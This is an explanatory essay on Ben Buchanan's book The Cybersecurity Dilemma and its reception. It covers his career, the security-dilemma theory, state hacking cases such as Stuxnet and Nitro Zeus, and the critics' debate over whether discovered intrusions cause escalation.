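# Ben Buchanan's The Cybersecurity Dilemma, his Harvard fellowship and his path to White House AI policy

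## The fellowship at Harvard and the idea of a security dilemma

Ben Buchanan is an American scholar of technology and international security who teaches at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. He worked in the White House throughout Joe Biden's presidency, part of that time as Special Advisor for AI, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile, *Ben Buchanan*. In his first book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), he argued that states hack each other's important networks partly to protect themselves, and that a state which finds the intruder has reason to fear an attack, so two governments with no wish to harm each other can still slide towards conflict. The book bears on AI policy because Buchanan later helped to make that policy, and because the same problem can arise with any technology that one state builds for protection and another takes for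 a weapon. In *The Intersection of New Technology and International Security*, an interview with McGee (2018) for a Georgetown journal, Buchanan treated hacking and AI as parts of a single interest in how new technology and international security meet.

### The Belfer Center and its Cyber Security Project

Buchanan did not plan an academic career. While studying for a master's degree at Georgetown University, he interned at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and he then worked on counterterrorism technology for the New York City police. He went on to do a doctorate in war studies at King's College London on a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for Americans to study in Britain. His supervisor was Thomas Rid, known for his sceptical book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*. Buchanan told McGee that there was no chance he would have done a PhD without the scholarship.

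His next post was at the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research centre at the Harvard Kennedy School. He joined its Cyber Security Project, which began with a $15 million gift from Robert Belfer and his family. The Belfer Center said the project aimed to build "a conceptual arsenal" for the ways states might wage or avoid conflict in cyberspace. The project's director, Michael Sulmeyer, came from the Pentagon, where he had been Director for Plans and Operations for Cyber Policy. He thought public debate focused too much on doomsday predictions, and he meant to study how deterrence works in cyberspace and how government and companies could work together in a crisis. The steering group included the political scientist Joseph Nye, the former CIA director David Petraeus and two former vice chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Buchanan was therefore writing about secret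 operations among people who had helped to plan or oversee them, and most of what he wrote there ends with advice to the American government.

The dates of the fellowship take some piecing together. The Harvard Crimson (2016) described Buchanan as a postdoctoral fellow on 28 October 2016. O'Reilly's *Benjamin Buchanan*, an undated biography that says the book is due "this year", may be older. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a roundtable of reviews with the same title as the book, still introduced him as a Harvard postdoctoral fellow on 19 January 2018. So did *Ben Buchanan*, a profile of him as a 2018 fellow of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He had left by 10 September 2018, when *SFS Welcomes New Faculty To Georgetown Community* (Houston and Fontaine, 2018) listed him among the new professors and described the fellowship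 in the past tense.

The range "2016 to 2017" is therefore too short. The centre offered 2016–17 fellows renewable ten-month terms, from September to June, and expected postdoctoral fellows to complete a book or another major publication, according to its call for fellows, which fundsforNGOs reposted. Two such terms, from September 2016 to June 2018, would fit everything above, though he may have arrived earlier.

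### The shorter papers and the Senate testimony

Buchanan's shorter work was mostly about Russia. In 2016 Russian hackers stole emails from the Democratic Party and from staff of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and passed them to WikiLeaks and other outlets. In *Hacking Chads*, published that October, Buchanan and Sulmeyer (2016) examined the security of American elections. They found that Russia had plausible motives and means for some kinds of interference, and that the people who built the country's voting systems had not made security a priority. They recommended voting machines that leave a paper trail, security checks before the vote and statistical audits after it. They also wanted the US government to state in advance how seriously it would take foreign interference.

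Two months later, Buchanan and Sulmeyer (2016) published *Russia and Cyber Operations*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They concluded that Russian intrusions served two purposes, collecting information and "holding targets at risk", or gaining the ability to disable something important if a conflict comes. A commander can quickly point a cruise missile at a new target, but a hacker usually has to find a way into the particular network, learn its layout and write code to suit it. A state that wants the option later therefore has to break in early. Their best example was the blackout in western Ukraine on 23 December 2015. After months of quiet reconnaissance inside the network, intruders manipulated almost sixty circuit breakers and substations and cut off power to more than 230,000 people.

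The recommendations are in tension with that analysis. Buchanan and Sulmeyer urged better defence and faster detection, and suggested that the United States collect more intelligence to help with both. They also raised the idea of punishing Russian hacking by manipulating SORM, the Russian state's system for monitoring telephone and internet traffic, but warned against doing so lightly. By their own account of how long it takes to gain access, American hackers would probably need to be inside the system well beforehand. In the book, Buchanan expects exactly this kind of presence to alarm the state whose systems have been entered.

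In *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, published in January 2017, Buchanan found that victims and security companies routinely overstate the skill of hackers, and that ordinary precautions would stop many intrusions. He compared two cases from 2015 that were both called "sophisticated". In one, Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, exposed a group it named Equation, very probably part of the US National Security Agency (NSA), whose code could survive inside a hard drive even after the owner wiped it. In the other, TalkTalk, a British telephone company, lost customer data to intruders who used an old and easily blocked technique; police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. A company that has lost its customers' data would rather blame a skilled attacker than its own neglect, and doing so also helps with its insurance claim.

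Buchanan wanted firmer criteria than the label, so he borrowed a scheme from David Aitel, a former NSA hacker, that grades an operation on six technical points, including how well the intruders hide the links between their operations and how hard their code is to remove. He added speed, mistakes and the ambition of the mission. He also noticed that the best hackers use their best tools sparingly. Researchers believed that Equation's hard-drive code had gone to only five targets, because each use risked exposing it. A crude tool is therefore weak evidence that the attacker is unskilled, and a victim who judges the danger from the code alone can overestimate or underestimate it.

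On 15 March 2017 Buchanan testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In his *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2017), he argued that Russian hacking went back some two decades, that investigators could often identify who was behind an intrusion, and that the United States had not found a way to deter operations like the one it had just suffered. For the second point he drew on a year's work with Rid, during which they had interviewed forensic experts in companies and several intelligence agencies. He closed with the subject of his book, asking for a strategy that would protect American interests without unduly threatening other nations, which he admitted would be hard to calibrate. In his written answers to Senator Dianne Feinstein, *Questions for the Record* (2017), he said the country had "the nicest rocks" for attack but lived in "the glassiest house".

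The confidence about attribution in the testimony is compatible with the book. The difficulty the book describes is judging why an intruder broke in, which can remain unclear even when the intruder's identity is known.

### How the book came about

Buchanan began the book before he went to Harvard. He told McGee that he wrote it "when I was a PhD student and then at Harvard", but this does not show that it is a revised version of his dissertation. The Belfer Center's page for the book dates the Oxford University Press edition to February 2017. *The Promise and Peril of Cyber Operations* (Buchanan and Evans, 2017), a recorded conversation released on 28 February, discusses the "new book", which fits that date. If the date in Professional Security's trade review, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2024), is right, Hurst published the British edition on 16 March, the day after the Senate hearing.

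*The Cybersecurity Dilemma* was published in 2017, but Open Library lists it under 2016 with a different subtitle, "Network Intrusions, Trust, and Fear in the International System". The entry probably dates from before publication, and nobody corrected it when the subtitle became "Hacking, Trust and Fear Between Nations".

Hurst's page for the book printed praise from several well-known people. Two of them were close to Buchanan. Rid had supervised his doctorate, and Nye sat on the project's steering group. The endorsement from Robert Jervis of Columbia University carries more weight, since Jervis largely developed the theory that Buchanan was applying.

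### The security dilemma from Butterfield to Jervis

Herbert Butterfield, a British historian, and John Herz, a German-born American political scientist, each described the problem around 1950, and Herz named it the "security dilemma". They began from what scholars of international relations call anarchy, meaning that no authority above states protects them from one another, so each must provide for its own safety. Most of the means for doing so, such as troops and missiles, can also hurt a state's neighbours. The neighbours can count the missiles but cannot verify the state's intentions, and even if they trust its present government, they have to consider what a later one might do.

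Butterfield contributed a psychological explanation. A government knows that it means no harm and finds it hard to believe that anyone could sincerely fear it. When a neighbour arms in response, the government sees unprovoked hostility and arms again. Both states end up less safe, although both wanted only safety. If one of them wants conquest, the other's fear is justified and there is no security dilemma in the strict sense.

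In "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma", an article of 1978, Jervis asked why this pressure is sometimes severe and sometimes mild. His answer turned on two conditions:

- **Whether offence has the advantage over defence.** Where attacking is easier, a government that waits may lose everything to a first strike, so it has to act on suspicion. Where defending is easier, it can afford to wait and see.
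- **Whether others can tell offence from defence.** A fortress cannot march on a neighbour's capital. If states can protect themselves with things like fortresses, they can do so without frightening anyone, and a state that buys something else gives its plans away.

The worst case, which Jervis called "doubly dangerous", is when offence has the advantage and offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones. The safest is when defence has the advantage and the two kinds of weapon can be told apart. If weapons look alike but defence is stronger, states still worry about each other, but they have time and can be secure together. If offence is stronger but recognisable, a peaceful state may struggle to protect itself by defensive means alone, but it will have warning of an aggressor.

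The usual illustration is the summer of 1914. The general staffs of Europe believed that a fast attack would decide a war, and each feared mobilising more slowly than its enemies. When Russia called up its army in July, its leaders could regard the order as a precaution and as support for Serbia. German planners meant to defeat France before the Russian army was ready, so they could not wait to find out whether the order was defensive. Trench warfare soon showed that defence was much stronger, but by then the belief in a fast attack had helped bring on the war. Historians still dispute how much of the war was due to this kind of fear rather than German ambition. In his reply to reviewers in the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, Buchanan drew the lesson that what policymakers believe about offence and defence matters more than the truth.

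Hacking is a natural case for the theory. Defense One's *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar* (2017) gave the example of implants, pieces of code left inside Russian networks for later use. An American president might want them only for retaliation, but they could also be used in an unprovoked attack, and Moscow would have to plan for that. Some scholars think the security dilemma is permanent, and others think states can escape it. Buchanan places himself in a middle group who think states can reduce the danger without removing it.

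### What the book's sources can show

Governments keep their hacking secret, so the quality of a book like this depends heavily on its sources. Buchanan used reports by security companies, statements by officials, and documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013.

The leaked files are the most valuable of these for his purpose. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University, a reviewer in the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, observed that a defensive intrusion differs from an offensive one largely in the intruder's intention. An agency's internal papers can reveal that intention, which is usually impossible to learn from the code alone. But the leaked files come from the United States and its close partners, and they stop in 2013. They contain little about why Russia or China enters foreign networks.

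Company reports are strongest on how intruders got in, which tools they used and how long they stayed. They cover only the operations that somebody caught, and may miss many others. *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* describes Project Sauron, a spying toolkit that ran for at least five years before anyone publicly exposed it. The reports also vary in quality. One company attributed the 2014 attack on Sony to Russia, but Buchanan rejected that conclusion and attributed the attack to North Korea.

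Slayton also worried that security companies, which sell protection, help to create the fear that Buchanan set out to explain through the reports they publish. Buchanan answered that rival companies often reach the same findings, and that some researchers, such as those at the civil society group Citizen Lab, have no profit motive. This is a good answer about technical facts but a weaker one about fear, since rival companies all gain from worried customers.

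Officials' statements are direct evidence of how governments talk about the threat, which matters in a theory about perception. In September 2015, the NSA's director, Michael Rogers, said that foreign states were working to get into the American power grid to "generate options and capabilities for themselves". But officials speak for a purpose. Slayton pointed out that claims about the strength of offence often double as requests for money and authority, and a public warning is a poor guide to what the same person would advise during a crisis. With this kind of material, it is hardest to document both the intruder's reasons for a single intrusion and how the victim's leaders privately interpreted it.

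## Buchanan's argument: why defensive hacking frightens other states

Buchanan starts from how hacking operations work, which he can document better than motives. In his reply to the reviewers in the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, he called this "the laws of physics that govern international hacking". From it he works out what a cautious government has reason to do. A state that may want to attack later has to break in early, and one that only wants to defend itself also gains by breaking in. A state that finds an intruder in an important network has good reason to feel threatened, whatever the intruder wanted. Buchanan calls these claims the three pillars of the cybersecurity dilemma.

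### Why states break in early

In their earlier paper on Russia, Buchanan and Sulmeyer explained why an attacker has to enter the target network well in advance. In the book, Buchanan divides the operation into eight stages, which Hilary Hurd lists in her 2017 review for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. The attackers choose a target, develop their tools, obtain authorisation, gain entry, set up a hidden channel for commands, move to the machines that matter, trigger the effect and confirm that it worked. Gaining useful access takes far more time and effort than triggering the effect.

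States have other reasons to start early. Hidden access can last for years, so a break-in today may still be useful in a later crisis. Success at one stage does little to speed up the next, because the intruders have to reorient themselves each time. A state that hacks often can also reuse code and experience, even though the finished attack usually works on only one network. Slayton made the fair objection in the roundtable that access can expire, since the owner may discover the intruder or replace the system. A state that wants to keep its options therefore has to keep renewing its access, rather than break in once and wait.

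The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious code that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility and reportedly came from the United States and Israel. Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, a scholar of Chinese strategy, returned to the case in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), which develops part of the argument more fully. Kaspersky had found that spying code preceded the attack code, and what the spying revealed shaped how Stuxnet manipulated the machines. This preparation was useful almost exclusively against Iran, and the same code could not have attacked North Korean centrifuges. Some attacks need no such groundwork. Iranian hackers flooded American banks with traffic in 2012, for example, but Buchanan and Cunningham note that this did little harm.

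Nitro Zeus fits Buchanan's argument more closely, because it prepared for an attack that Washington hoped to avoid. Mazzetti and Sanger (2016) reported in *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* that, in the early Obama years, the United States planned to disable Iran's air defences, communications and crucial parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and a war followed. At one point the plan occupied thousands of military and intelligence staff. It also envisaged spending tens of millions of dollars and placing electronic devices in Iranian networks, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS's summary of the same reporting. The government shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear deal.

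Accounts differ on what Nitro Zeus targeted. In his review of the book, Lucas Kello of Oxford University lists the underground nuclear site at Fordo among the targets, along with Iran's financial and transport systems (Kello (2017), *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*). SBS describes the Fordo plan as separate. Either way, the purpose was to give the president an alternative to full-scale war. Speaking to Defense One, Buchanan asked whether the Iranians, if they had found the preparations, would have recognised a contingency plan or feared an immediate attack.

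President Obama made this kind of preparation general policy in the autumn of 2012, when he signed the secret Presidential Policy Directive 20, which Snowden later leaked. The directive required agencies to identify foreign targets of national importance and to build and maintain the means of attacking them, with the caveat that this could take considerable time where access did not already exist. Chinese military authors also argue that a cyber attack with significant effects requires ample earlier preparation, in a 2015 book from Chinese military institutes quoted in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*.

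### Why defenders break in too

Buchanan's second pillar is that states also have defensive reasons to enter foreign networks, so a state that finds an intruder cannot be certain that an attack is being prepared. In a defensive intrusion, a state enters another's network to learn about, detect or stop its hacking. A defender that watches only its own networks has to work from the traces intruders leave there. If it gets into the intruders' own computers, it can see which tools they are building and whom they mean to target, and it may discover break-ins it had missed.

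American law forbids companies from hacking back at their attackers, but the government can do so, and can even hack first. In *Where Thucydides Meets Cyberspace*, a summary of the book for the Council on Foreign Relations, Buchanan describes how the NSA got into computers that Chinese operators were using for intrusions. The agency identified past victims and future targets, and collected information on the operators and their tools. The United States used this knowledge to guide its defences.

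Such knowledge is valuable because a hacking operation depends on surprise. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, said that anyone who knows much about a cyber capability can defend against it very easily. A defender who learns which flaw an intruder relies on may be able to close it, whereas an army that steals the plans of a tank still has to stop the tank. Breaking in also saves money, because protecting every machine in a country is prohibitively expensive and an attacker needs only one way in. Buchanan conceded to Defense One that if firewalls could stop every intrusion, the United States would not need to enter Chinese networks to defend itself.

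The NSA's files show why the agency broke in, but Buchanan could only wonder how Chinese officials would have reacted if they had uncovered the operation.

### Why the victim fears the worst

An intruder who can copy files can often delete them. Buchanan points to the attacks on the oil company Saudi Aramco, the film studio Sony Pictures and the casino company Sands, in which hackers wiped data from company computers. He writes that each attack needed no more access than a defensive intrusion would. The intruder's purpose can also change without any outward sign. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* cites some evidence that the first Ukrainian blackout began as espionage and only later became an attack. A 2013 Chinese military textbook describes the change from surveillance to attack as a matter of pressing a key.

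Besides sabotaging a network, an intruder may use it as a base for entering others, or learn enough about the victim's plans and weapons to gain an advantage in a future war. If the network belongs to an intelligence agency, its staff have to work out which of their secrets and methods are still safe, which takes time away from their other work.

A spy may cause damage without intending to. Buchanan's example is the failure of Syria's internet in 2012, during the civil war. Snowden told the journalist James Bamford that NSA hackers had caused it by accident when they broke a central router at a major Syrian internet provider while trying to tap it, a claim summarised in Volz (2014), *Snowden Says the NSA Shut Down Syria's Internet*. The evidence is thin. Snowden was repeating what an intelligence officer had told him, according to the passage quoted in Meister's *Internet-Blackout in Syrien*,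 and Buchanan himself told Defense One that the particulars were hard to establish. He also placed the outage in September, whereas Meister's site reported it on 29 November. Still, such an accident is plausible, and a government that finds a foreign agency inside its telephone or power system has to allow for one.

The victim does have some clues about the intruder's intent. An intruder in the control system of a power station is more likely to be preparing an attack than one in a foreign ministry's email. It may also be a warning if the intruder communicates more often with its hidden code or launches a small test attack. But ordinary spying can produce some of the same signs, and an attack can come without them. In Buchanan's account, leaders' judgement will therefore also depend on how much they trust the intruding state, how important the network is and how dangerous they believe hacking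 is in general. After Russian hackers got into Pentagon systems in 2015, the defence secretary, Ash Carter, said it "can't be good for anybody to be inside of our networks", whatever the motive.

### A worked example

Mark Peters, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, complained in his 2021 review, *Ben Buchanan, The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, that the book never follows a single case from each state's point of view. A hypothetical case can do this.

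Hackers from state B's army have been stealing files from companies in state A. A's intelligence agency enters the army's network to find out which companies the hackers will target next. It has no plan to damage anything. Months later, ships from the two countries collide and both governments put their forces on alert. B's technicians search their systems more thoroughly than usual and find A's code on a network that also carries orders to air-defence units. They can tell that the code belongs to A but not what it is for.

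A could try to reassure B, but it has reasons to keep quiet. An explanation would help B find the rest of A's code and would reveal how much A knows about B's hackers. B would also have little reason to believe the explanation, since A could use the same access for something else the next day.

B can wait and watch, or it can respond by rebuilding the network and breaking into A's military systems to find out what A is planning. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose B's advisers see a 5 per cent chance that A is preparing an attack, which would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Waiting then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 units. Responding involves a certain loss of 20 units but would reduce the loss from an attack to 200, so its expected loss is 20 + (0.05 × 200), or 30 units. B does better to respond, even though its advisers are 95 per cent sure that no attack is coming.

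This leaves out the possibility that the response will frighten A. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the response leads to a clash in which B loses 300 units, the expected loss from responding rises by 30.

| Situation | Chance that A is preparing an attack | Expected loss if B waits | Expected loss if B responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, B ignores A's reaction | 5% | 50 | 30 |
| Calm, B allows for A's reaction | 5% | 50 | 60 |
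| Crisis, B allows for A's reaction | 10% | 100 | 70 |

In general, B should respond when *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that an attack is coming, *L* is the loss it would cause, *s* is the share of that loss that a response would prevent, and *C* is the full cost of responding, including the risk of a clash. With these figures, the chance of an attack has to exceed 2.5 per cent if B ignores A's reaction and 6.25 per cent if B takes it into account.

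B may well ignore A's reaction because, as Butterfield explained, it regards its own intrusion as self-defence and does not expect A to fear it. When A's technicians find B's code in a military network during a crisis, they face the same calculation. Escalation, in which the conflict grows more severe as each side responds to the other, can begin this way between two states that only wanted to protect themselves.

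The sum explains countermeasures more easily than war. B would lose far more than 20 units by launching an armed strike, so a small chance of attack would rarely justify one. Buchanan and Cunningham think the danger is greatest when leaders believe they are about to lose the use of important forces. Leaders would prefer to investigate and remove the intruder first, but in a crisis they may not have time.

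### Why the usual remedies fail

Jervis's solution, relying on plainly defensive weapons, works for mines and fortifications because they do not threaten anyone who stays away from them. A defensive intrusion threatens its victim even if the victim stays away from the intruder. In a passage that Peters quotes, Buchanan argues that even if the victim somehow concludes that an intrusion is purely defensive, it still has a potential enemy inside its network who poses a future threat. Knowing the intruder's present motive would therefore reduce the victim's fear but not remove it.

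Cyber arms control is hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and visit the factories that make them, but code, as Kello notes, is nearly massless. He considers intrusion the only practical way to learn what another state has built. A treaty that relied on such checks would require the same intrusions that alarm other states.

States can also try to show restraint by adopting a defensive doctrine or giving up certain operations, but nobody can see a state staying out of a network. Directive 20 shows why public assurances are unconvincing. The White House released a fact sheet that mentioned "exercising restraint" but not offensive capabilities, while the secret directive required agencies to prepare them. The White House may have meant both, since the directive also required the president's approval for any operation likely to have significant consequences. But a foreign government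 that had read only the fact sheet would have had a poor understanding of American policy.

Buchanan doubts the view of some scholars that democracies will have less trouble with one another because they are more open and seldom go to war among themselves. A government confident in the virtue of its own political system may assume that others can see its good intentions, and so underestimate the fear it causes. Buchanan also does not expect much help from a belief that defence has the advantage, since most policymakers think offence does.

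He adds two difficulties that scholars of the older security dilemma had mostly taken for granted. One is how much states know about each other's capabilities. Buchanan argues that partial knowledge is the most dangerous, and that this is what states have of each other's hacking. A government that knew nothing of its rival's hacking would have little to react to, and one that knew everything could judge the danger accurately. In practice, officials know that their rivals have offensive tools, and sometimes find one, but they do not know how powerful the rest are or where they are hidden. The rivals cannot easily tell them, because a tool that the other side understands may stop working.

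States also have no agreed status quo in hacking. A government usually judges whether a rival's move is threatening by comparing it with what the rival normally does. The nuclear powers eventually reached some shared understanding of what nuclear weapons and missile defences meant, so each could notice when another departed from it. Without a comparable understanding of hacking, one government may regard code it has hidden in a foreign power grid as routine planning, while the government that finds it sees the first step in a war.

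### Three objections

Buchanan argues, as he also told the Senate, that investigators can often identify an intruder. This is his answer to the objection that states cannot fear an intruder they cannot identify. When investigators are unsure who is responsible, the uncertainty can lead to more intrusions, because governments have a reason to break into the likely suspects' networks to look for evidence. Hurd made a similar point about the attack on Sony, asking how Washington could have known that North Korea was responsible without entering foreign networks.

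Another objection is that hacking cannot destroy a state, so it cannot cause the kind of fear that nuclear weapons or invading armies do. Buchanan answers that governments respond to many dangers that fall short of destruction. A regional power cut, or air defences that fail in wartime, would be serious enough. His answer shows that a government would respond to an intrusion, though not necessarily in a drastic way, and the comparatively low stakes may make restraint easier.

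The last objection is that when one state is much better at hacking than another, discovering a single intrusion may not change how threatened either feels, because the weaker state already felt exposed and the stronger one still feels safe. Buchanan replies that some rivals are closely enough matched for the dilemma to apply in full, and that powerful states also worry about weak ones, since rich countries depend heavily on networks that a poorer opponent can attack. He also expected the problem to spread as more countries learned to hack, and suggested to Defense One that India and Pakistan might stumble into a version of it that outsiders had not foreseen.

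### What Buchanan proposed

None of Buchanan's proposals requires states to stop hacking one another. The first is better ordinary security, which he calls baseline defences. Most successful intrusions use known flaws that the victim could in principle have fixed. In 2015 hackers stole the personal data of millions of American government employees from the Office of Personnel Management, which relied on outdated systems and did not require a second proof of identity at login. If simple precautions kept more intruders out, officials would make fewer alarming discoveries and could remove the remaining intruders sooner. In the worked example, this lowers the loss B expects from an attack. It also doesn't frighten other states, because a state can do it entirely within its own networks.

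He also wants the most capable states to build bilateral trust, partly through better communication in a crisis. This is meant to make a harmless explanation easier to believe, so that B lowers its 10 per cent estimate of the chance of an attack. Hurd noted that the book gives little detail about how states would do this, and she wondered how well Cold War methods would apply.

A government can take some steps alone. It can report zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, so that the makers can repair them. It can also support strong encryption, although this makes its own spying harder. Both steps are convincing because a state that planned to attack would be reluctant to give up useful tools. They also make everyone's networks safer. This is Buchanan's way around the weakness of ordinary promises, since other countries can see the repaired flaw. They still cannot see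 how many flaws the government has kept, so the signal is only partial.

Finally, Buchanan recommends that a state announce in advance how it will treat intrusions into its important networks, to help establish the status quo that is missing. An intruder that knows which systems the other side considers vital can stay out of them, or at least won't be surprised by the reaction. He adds that a government could respond to hacking with something other than more hacking.

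Hurd found these recommendations sound but doubted that the United States would accept limits on itself. She illustrated the mood in Washington by quoting H. R. McMaster, then President Trump's national security adviser, and his colleague Gary Cohn, who had just described the world as an arena in which nations compete for advantage.

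## The critics' case, and the evidence on escalation

Hurd's doubts were about what Washington would accept. Academic reviewers praised Buchanan's account of how hacking works but questioned his argument. In the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto thought the chapters on the first two pillars belonged on university reading lists. He found the third pillar, that a discovered intrusion can lead to escalation, "less convincing". Slayton disputed that offence has the advantage in cyberspace, and Nina Kollars of Franklin & Marshall College asked whether states are the right actors to study.

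### Does a discovered intrusion cause escalation?

Lindsay began by noting that governments that suffered disruptive attacks or large spying campaigns had done nothing, imposed economic sanctions or retaliated covertly and with restraint. He suggested that states turn to hacking mainly when they want to compete without a war, so they choose operations too mild to provoke serious retaliation. Most hacking therefore takes place in the grey zone, where activity is hostile but falls short of armed conflict. The victim usually does not want a war either, and both sides tacitly keep the contest there.

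He also thought intruders had good reason to keep spying rather than attack, because a failed attack exposes their tools and ends any spying that depended on them. Buchanan had shown that precise attacks are difficult, so a skilled intruder should doubt that one will work. Discovering the intrusion may even make the victim more willing to compromise, if it learns that its rival would have a decisive advantage in a war or cares more about the dispute.

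Lindsay's historical model was the Cold War, when the superpowers spied on each other aggressively and learned what the other cared about and where it would resist. He cited research by Brendan Green and Austin Long on American plans to destroy Soviet nuclear forces, which relied on secret intelligence. As the Soviets detected these efforts, they came to understand their own disadvantage better. Stability at more dangerous levels may therefore require tolerating constant low-level conflict. Lindsay pointed out that even Buchanan's opening story, about an American spy plane that strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban missile crisis, ended without a war. The incident is weak evidence for either side, however, because it is a single case and luck played a part.

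In 2018, Buchanan conceded that no state had ever answered a cyber attack with a physical strike, and that the vast majority of operations stayed in the grey zone. But he called the evidence mixed, because officials often think about spying in military terms, and he gave two American cases from the 1990s.

In the first, known as Solar Sunrise, intruders entered the US military's logistics and communications networks in 1998, during tensions with Iraq. Officials feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were preparing a crippling attack. John Campbell, the Joint Staff general in charge of information operations, worried that disabling one part of the system could delay a deployment. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* recounts that several parts of the government had begun preparing a response before investigators traced the intrusion to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

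The second case, Moonlight Maze, was a Russian spying campaign against unclassified American networks in 1998 and 1999. Richard Clarke, a senior White House official, called it "cyberwar reconnaissance". John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told Congress's intelligence committees in a classified briefing that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". The United States also hacked Russian computers to find out more.

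Both cases show that officials can mistake a lesser intrusion for something close to war. Solar Sunrise also shows that they can suspect the wrong country, but it isn't an example of two states misreading each other, because no state was behind the intrusion. Moonlight Maze fits the theory better, since one state's spying alarmed another and led it to make a defensive intrusion of its own. But neither case led to the use of force, and neither happened during a major crisis, so officials had time to investigate. Hamre's strong language is also hard to interpret, because he was speaking to politicians who helped decide his department's powers and budget.

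Buchanan still feared that an intrusion might come to light during a crisis, when leaders may be less restrained. He added that perceptions change with governments, and he expected historians to find the Obama administration more reserved than Trump's. When Lindsay wrote that awareness of the cybersecurity dilemma might help to disarm it, Buchanan replied that this was why he had written the book. By the end of the exchange, they disagreed mainly about how well earlier restraint would hold in a crisis.

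### Does offence have the advantage?

Slayton thought the offence-defence balance existed only between particular opponents, so it made no sense to speak of one balance for the whole of cyberspace. Breaking into an office network connected to the internet is much easier than breaking into an isolated network in a hostile country, and a well-managed organisation can defend itself more cheaply than a badly managed one. She had concluded in her own study of Stuxnet that the operation probably favoured the defence, although people often cite it as proof of the attacker's power.

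She was surprised that Buchanan seemed to accept a general offensive advantage, since he devoted a chapter to the attacker's difficulties and recommended investment in basic defences. Buchanan answered that he had never meant to claim one, and agreed with her that the balance depends on the opponents. He relied instead on his point that policymakers commonly think offence has the advantage, citing President Obama, military and intelligence leaders and Chinese doctrine.

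Kello shared Slayton's reading, writing that Buchanan, like most policymakers, accepts that offence has a notable advantage. Buchanan had told Defense One that there was "nearly universal acknowledgement that offense has the advantage", and "acknowledgement" normally implies that the thing acknowledged is true. His later clarification is consistent with his theory, but the earlier wording gave readers good reason to misunderstand him.

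The distinction affects what governments could do about the problem. If attackers had the advantage everywhere, only better technology would help. But if leaders exaggerate that advantage, accurate information could make them less fearful, although agencies and companies that benefit from the exaggeration might resist correcting it.

Even if hacking favours the attacker, it could make war less attractive. Slayton cited the political scientist Erik Gartzke, who reasoned that an advancing army usually depends more on its communications than a defending one. If hackers can easily disrupt communications, they will hurt the invader more. Easy hacking would then favour defence in the war as a whole and weaken the security dilemma.

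Slayton also objected to the book's definition, in which states break into networks to protect their own cybersecurity. The United States and Israel used Stuxnet to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon without the bombing that some Israelis wanted. China has stolen industrial secrets for economic and sometimes military gain. Reassurance would do little to stop theft for profit, since fear is not the motive. Stuxnet also supports Lindsay's view that states sometimes hack to avoid using force. Buchanan did not answer this point directly in his reply.

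### Are states the right actors to study?

Kollars accepted that the theory works if states are the only actors that matter, but she doubted that they are. Skilled hackers move in and out of government service. In his introduction to the roundtable, Nye mentioned Chinese hackers who worked for the army during the day and for themselves in the evening. In October 2016, a network of tens of thousands of hijacked household devices, called Mirai, disrupted websites across Europe and the United States. The journalist Brian Krebs traced Mirai to a commercial feud over players of the video game Minecraft.

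Kollars added that states may be uncertain how closely a hacker is connected to a state, as well as about a state's intentions and weapons, the more familiar problem. She thought this might encourage restraint, because a government that cannot tell whether a rival ordered an intrusion or only benefited from it may hesitate to retaliate. Kello thought private hackers made the danger worse. He cited the teenagers of 1998 and the private culprits behind attacks on Estonia and Georgia, and argued that including such people would have strengthened Buchanan's thesis.

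Buchanan welcomed research on private hackers but was more sceptical about their power. American intelligence agencies have secret arrangements with telecommunications companies that no individual could match. In 2015 China used its national internet filter to attack GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Buchanan was more interested in private researchers' ability to expose secret operations, some of which had probably cost tens of millions of dollars.

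His answer is convincing about capability but less so about misperception. A weak actor can still cause a dangerous mistake, as in Solar Sunrise, one of his two main examples.

### Wargames, surveys and records of incidents

Lindsay's case drew on wargames at the US Naval War College. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* compares six of these games from 2011 to 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. The adversary, the players and the intensity of the crisis varied. In five games, players launched cyber attacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to hack, and some feared that a cyber attack could lead to nuclear war.

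Yet no American team in the six games retaliated for a cyber attack, even when the organisers told players who was responsible and the damage to allied countries was comparable to that of nuclear weapons. One player explained that cyber was "different psychologically". Teams were also restrained in using cyber weapons, except for one whose leader was unusually willing to take risks. He began with cyber attacks on domestic and military targets and followed them with a large conventional offensive.

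Schneider thought the restraint might be peculiar to Americans, who can rely on superior conventional and nuclear forces. Or people in general might not have the same instinctive reaction to an invisible attack as to a physical one. The games could not settle this. They also tested reactions to attacks that had already happened, whereas Buchanan is concerned with the discovery of an intruder who might attack later. Leaders who can absorb the damage from an attack may still act to avoid losing an important weapon.

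Other research has produced similar findings. In a survey by Sarah Kreps and Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate for hacking than for other kinds of attack with the same effects. In simulations described by The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, players tended to try military, economic or diplomatic measures before cyber ones. Those playing authoritarian governments escalated to cyber measures 35 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those playing democracies.

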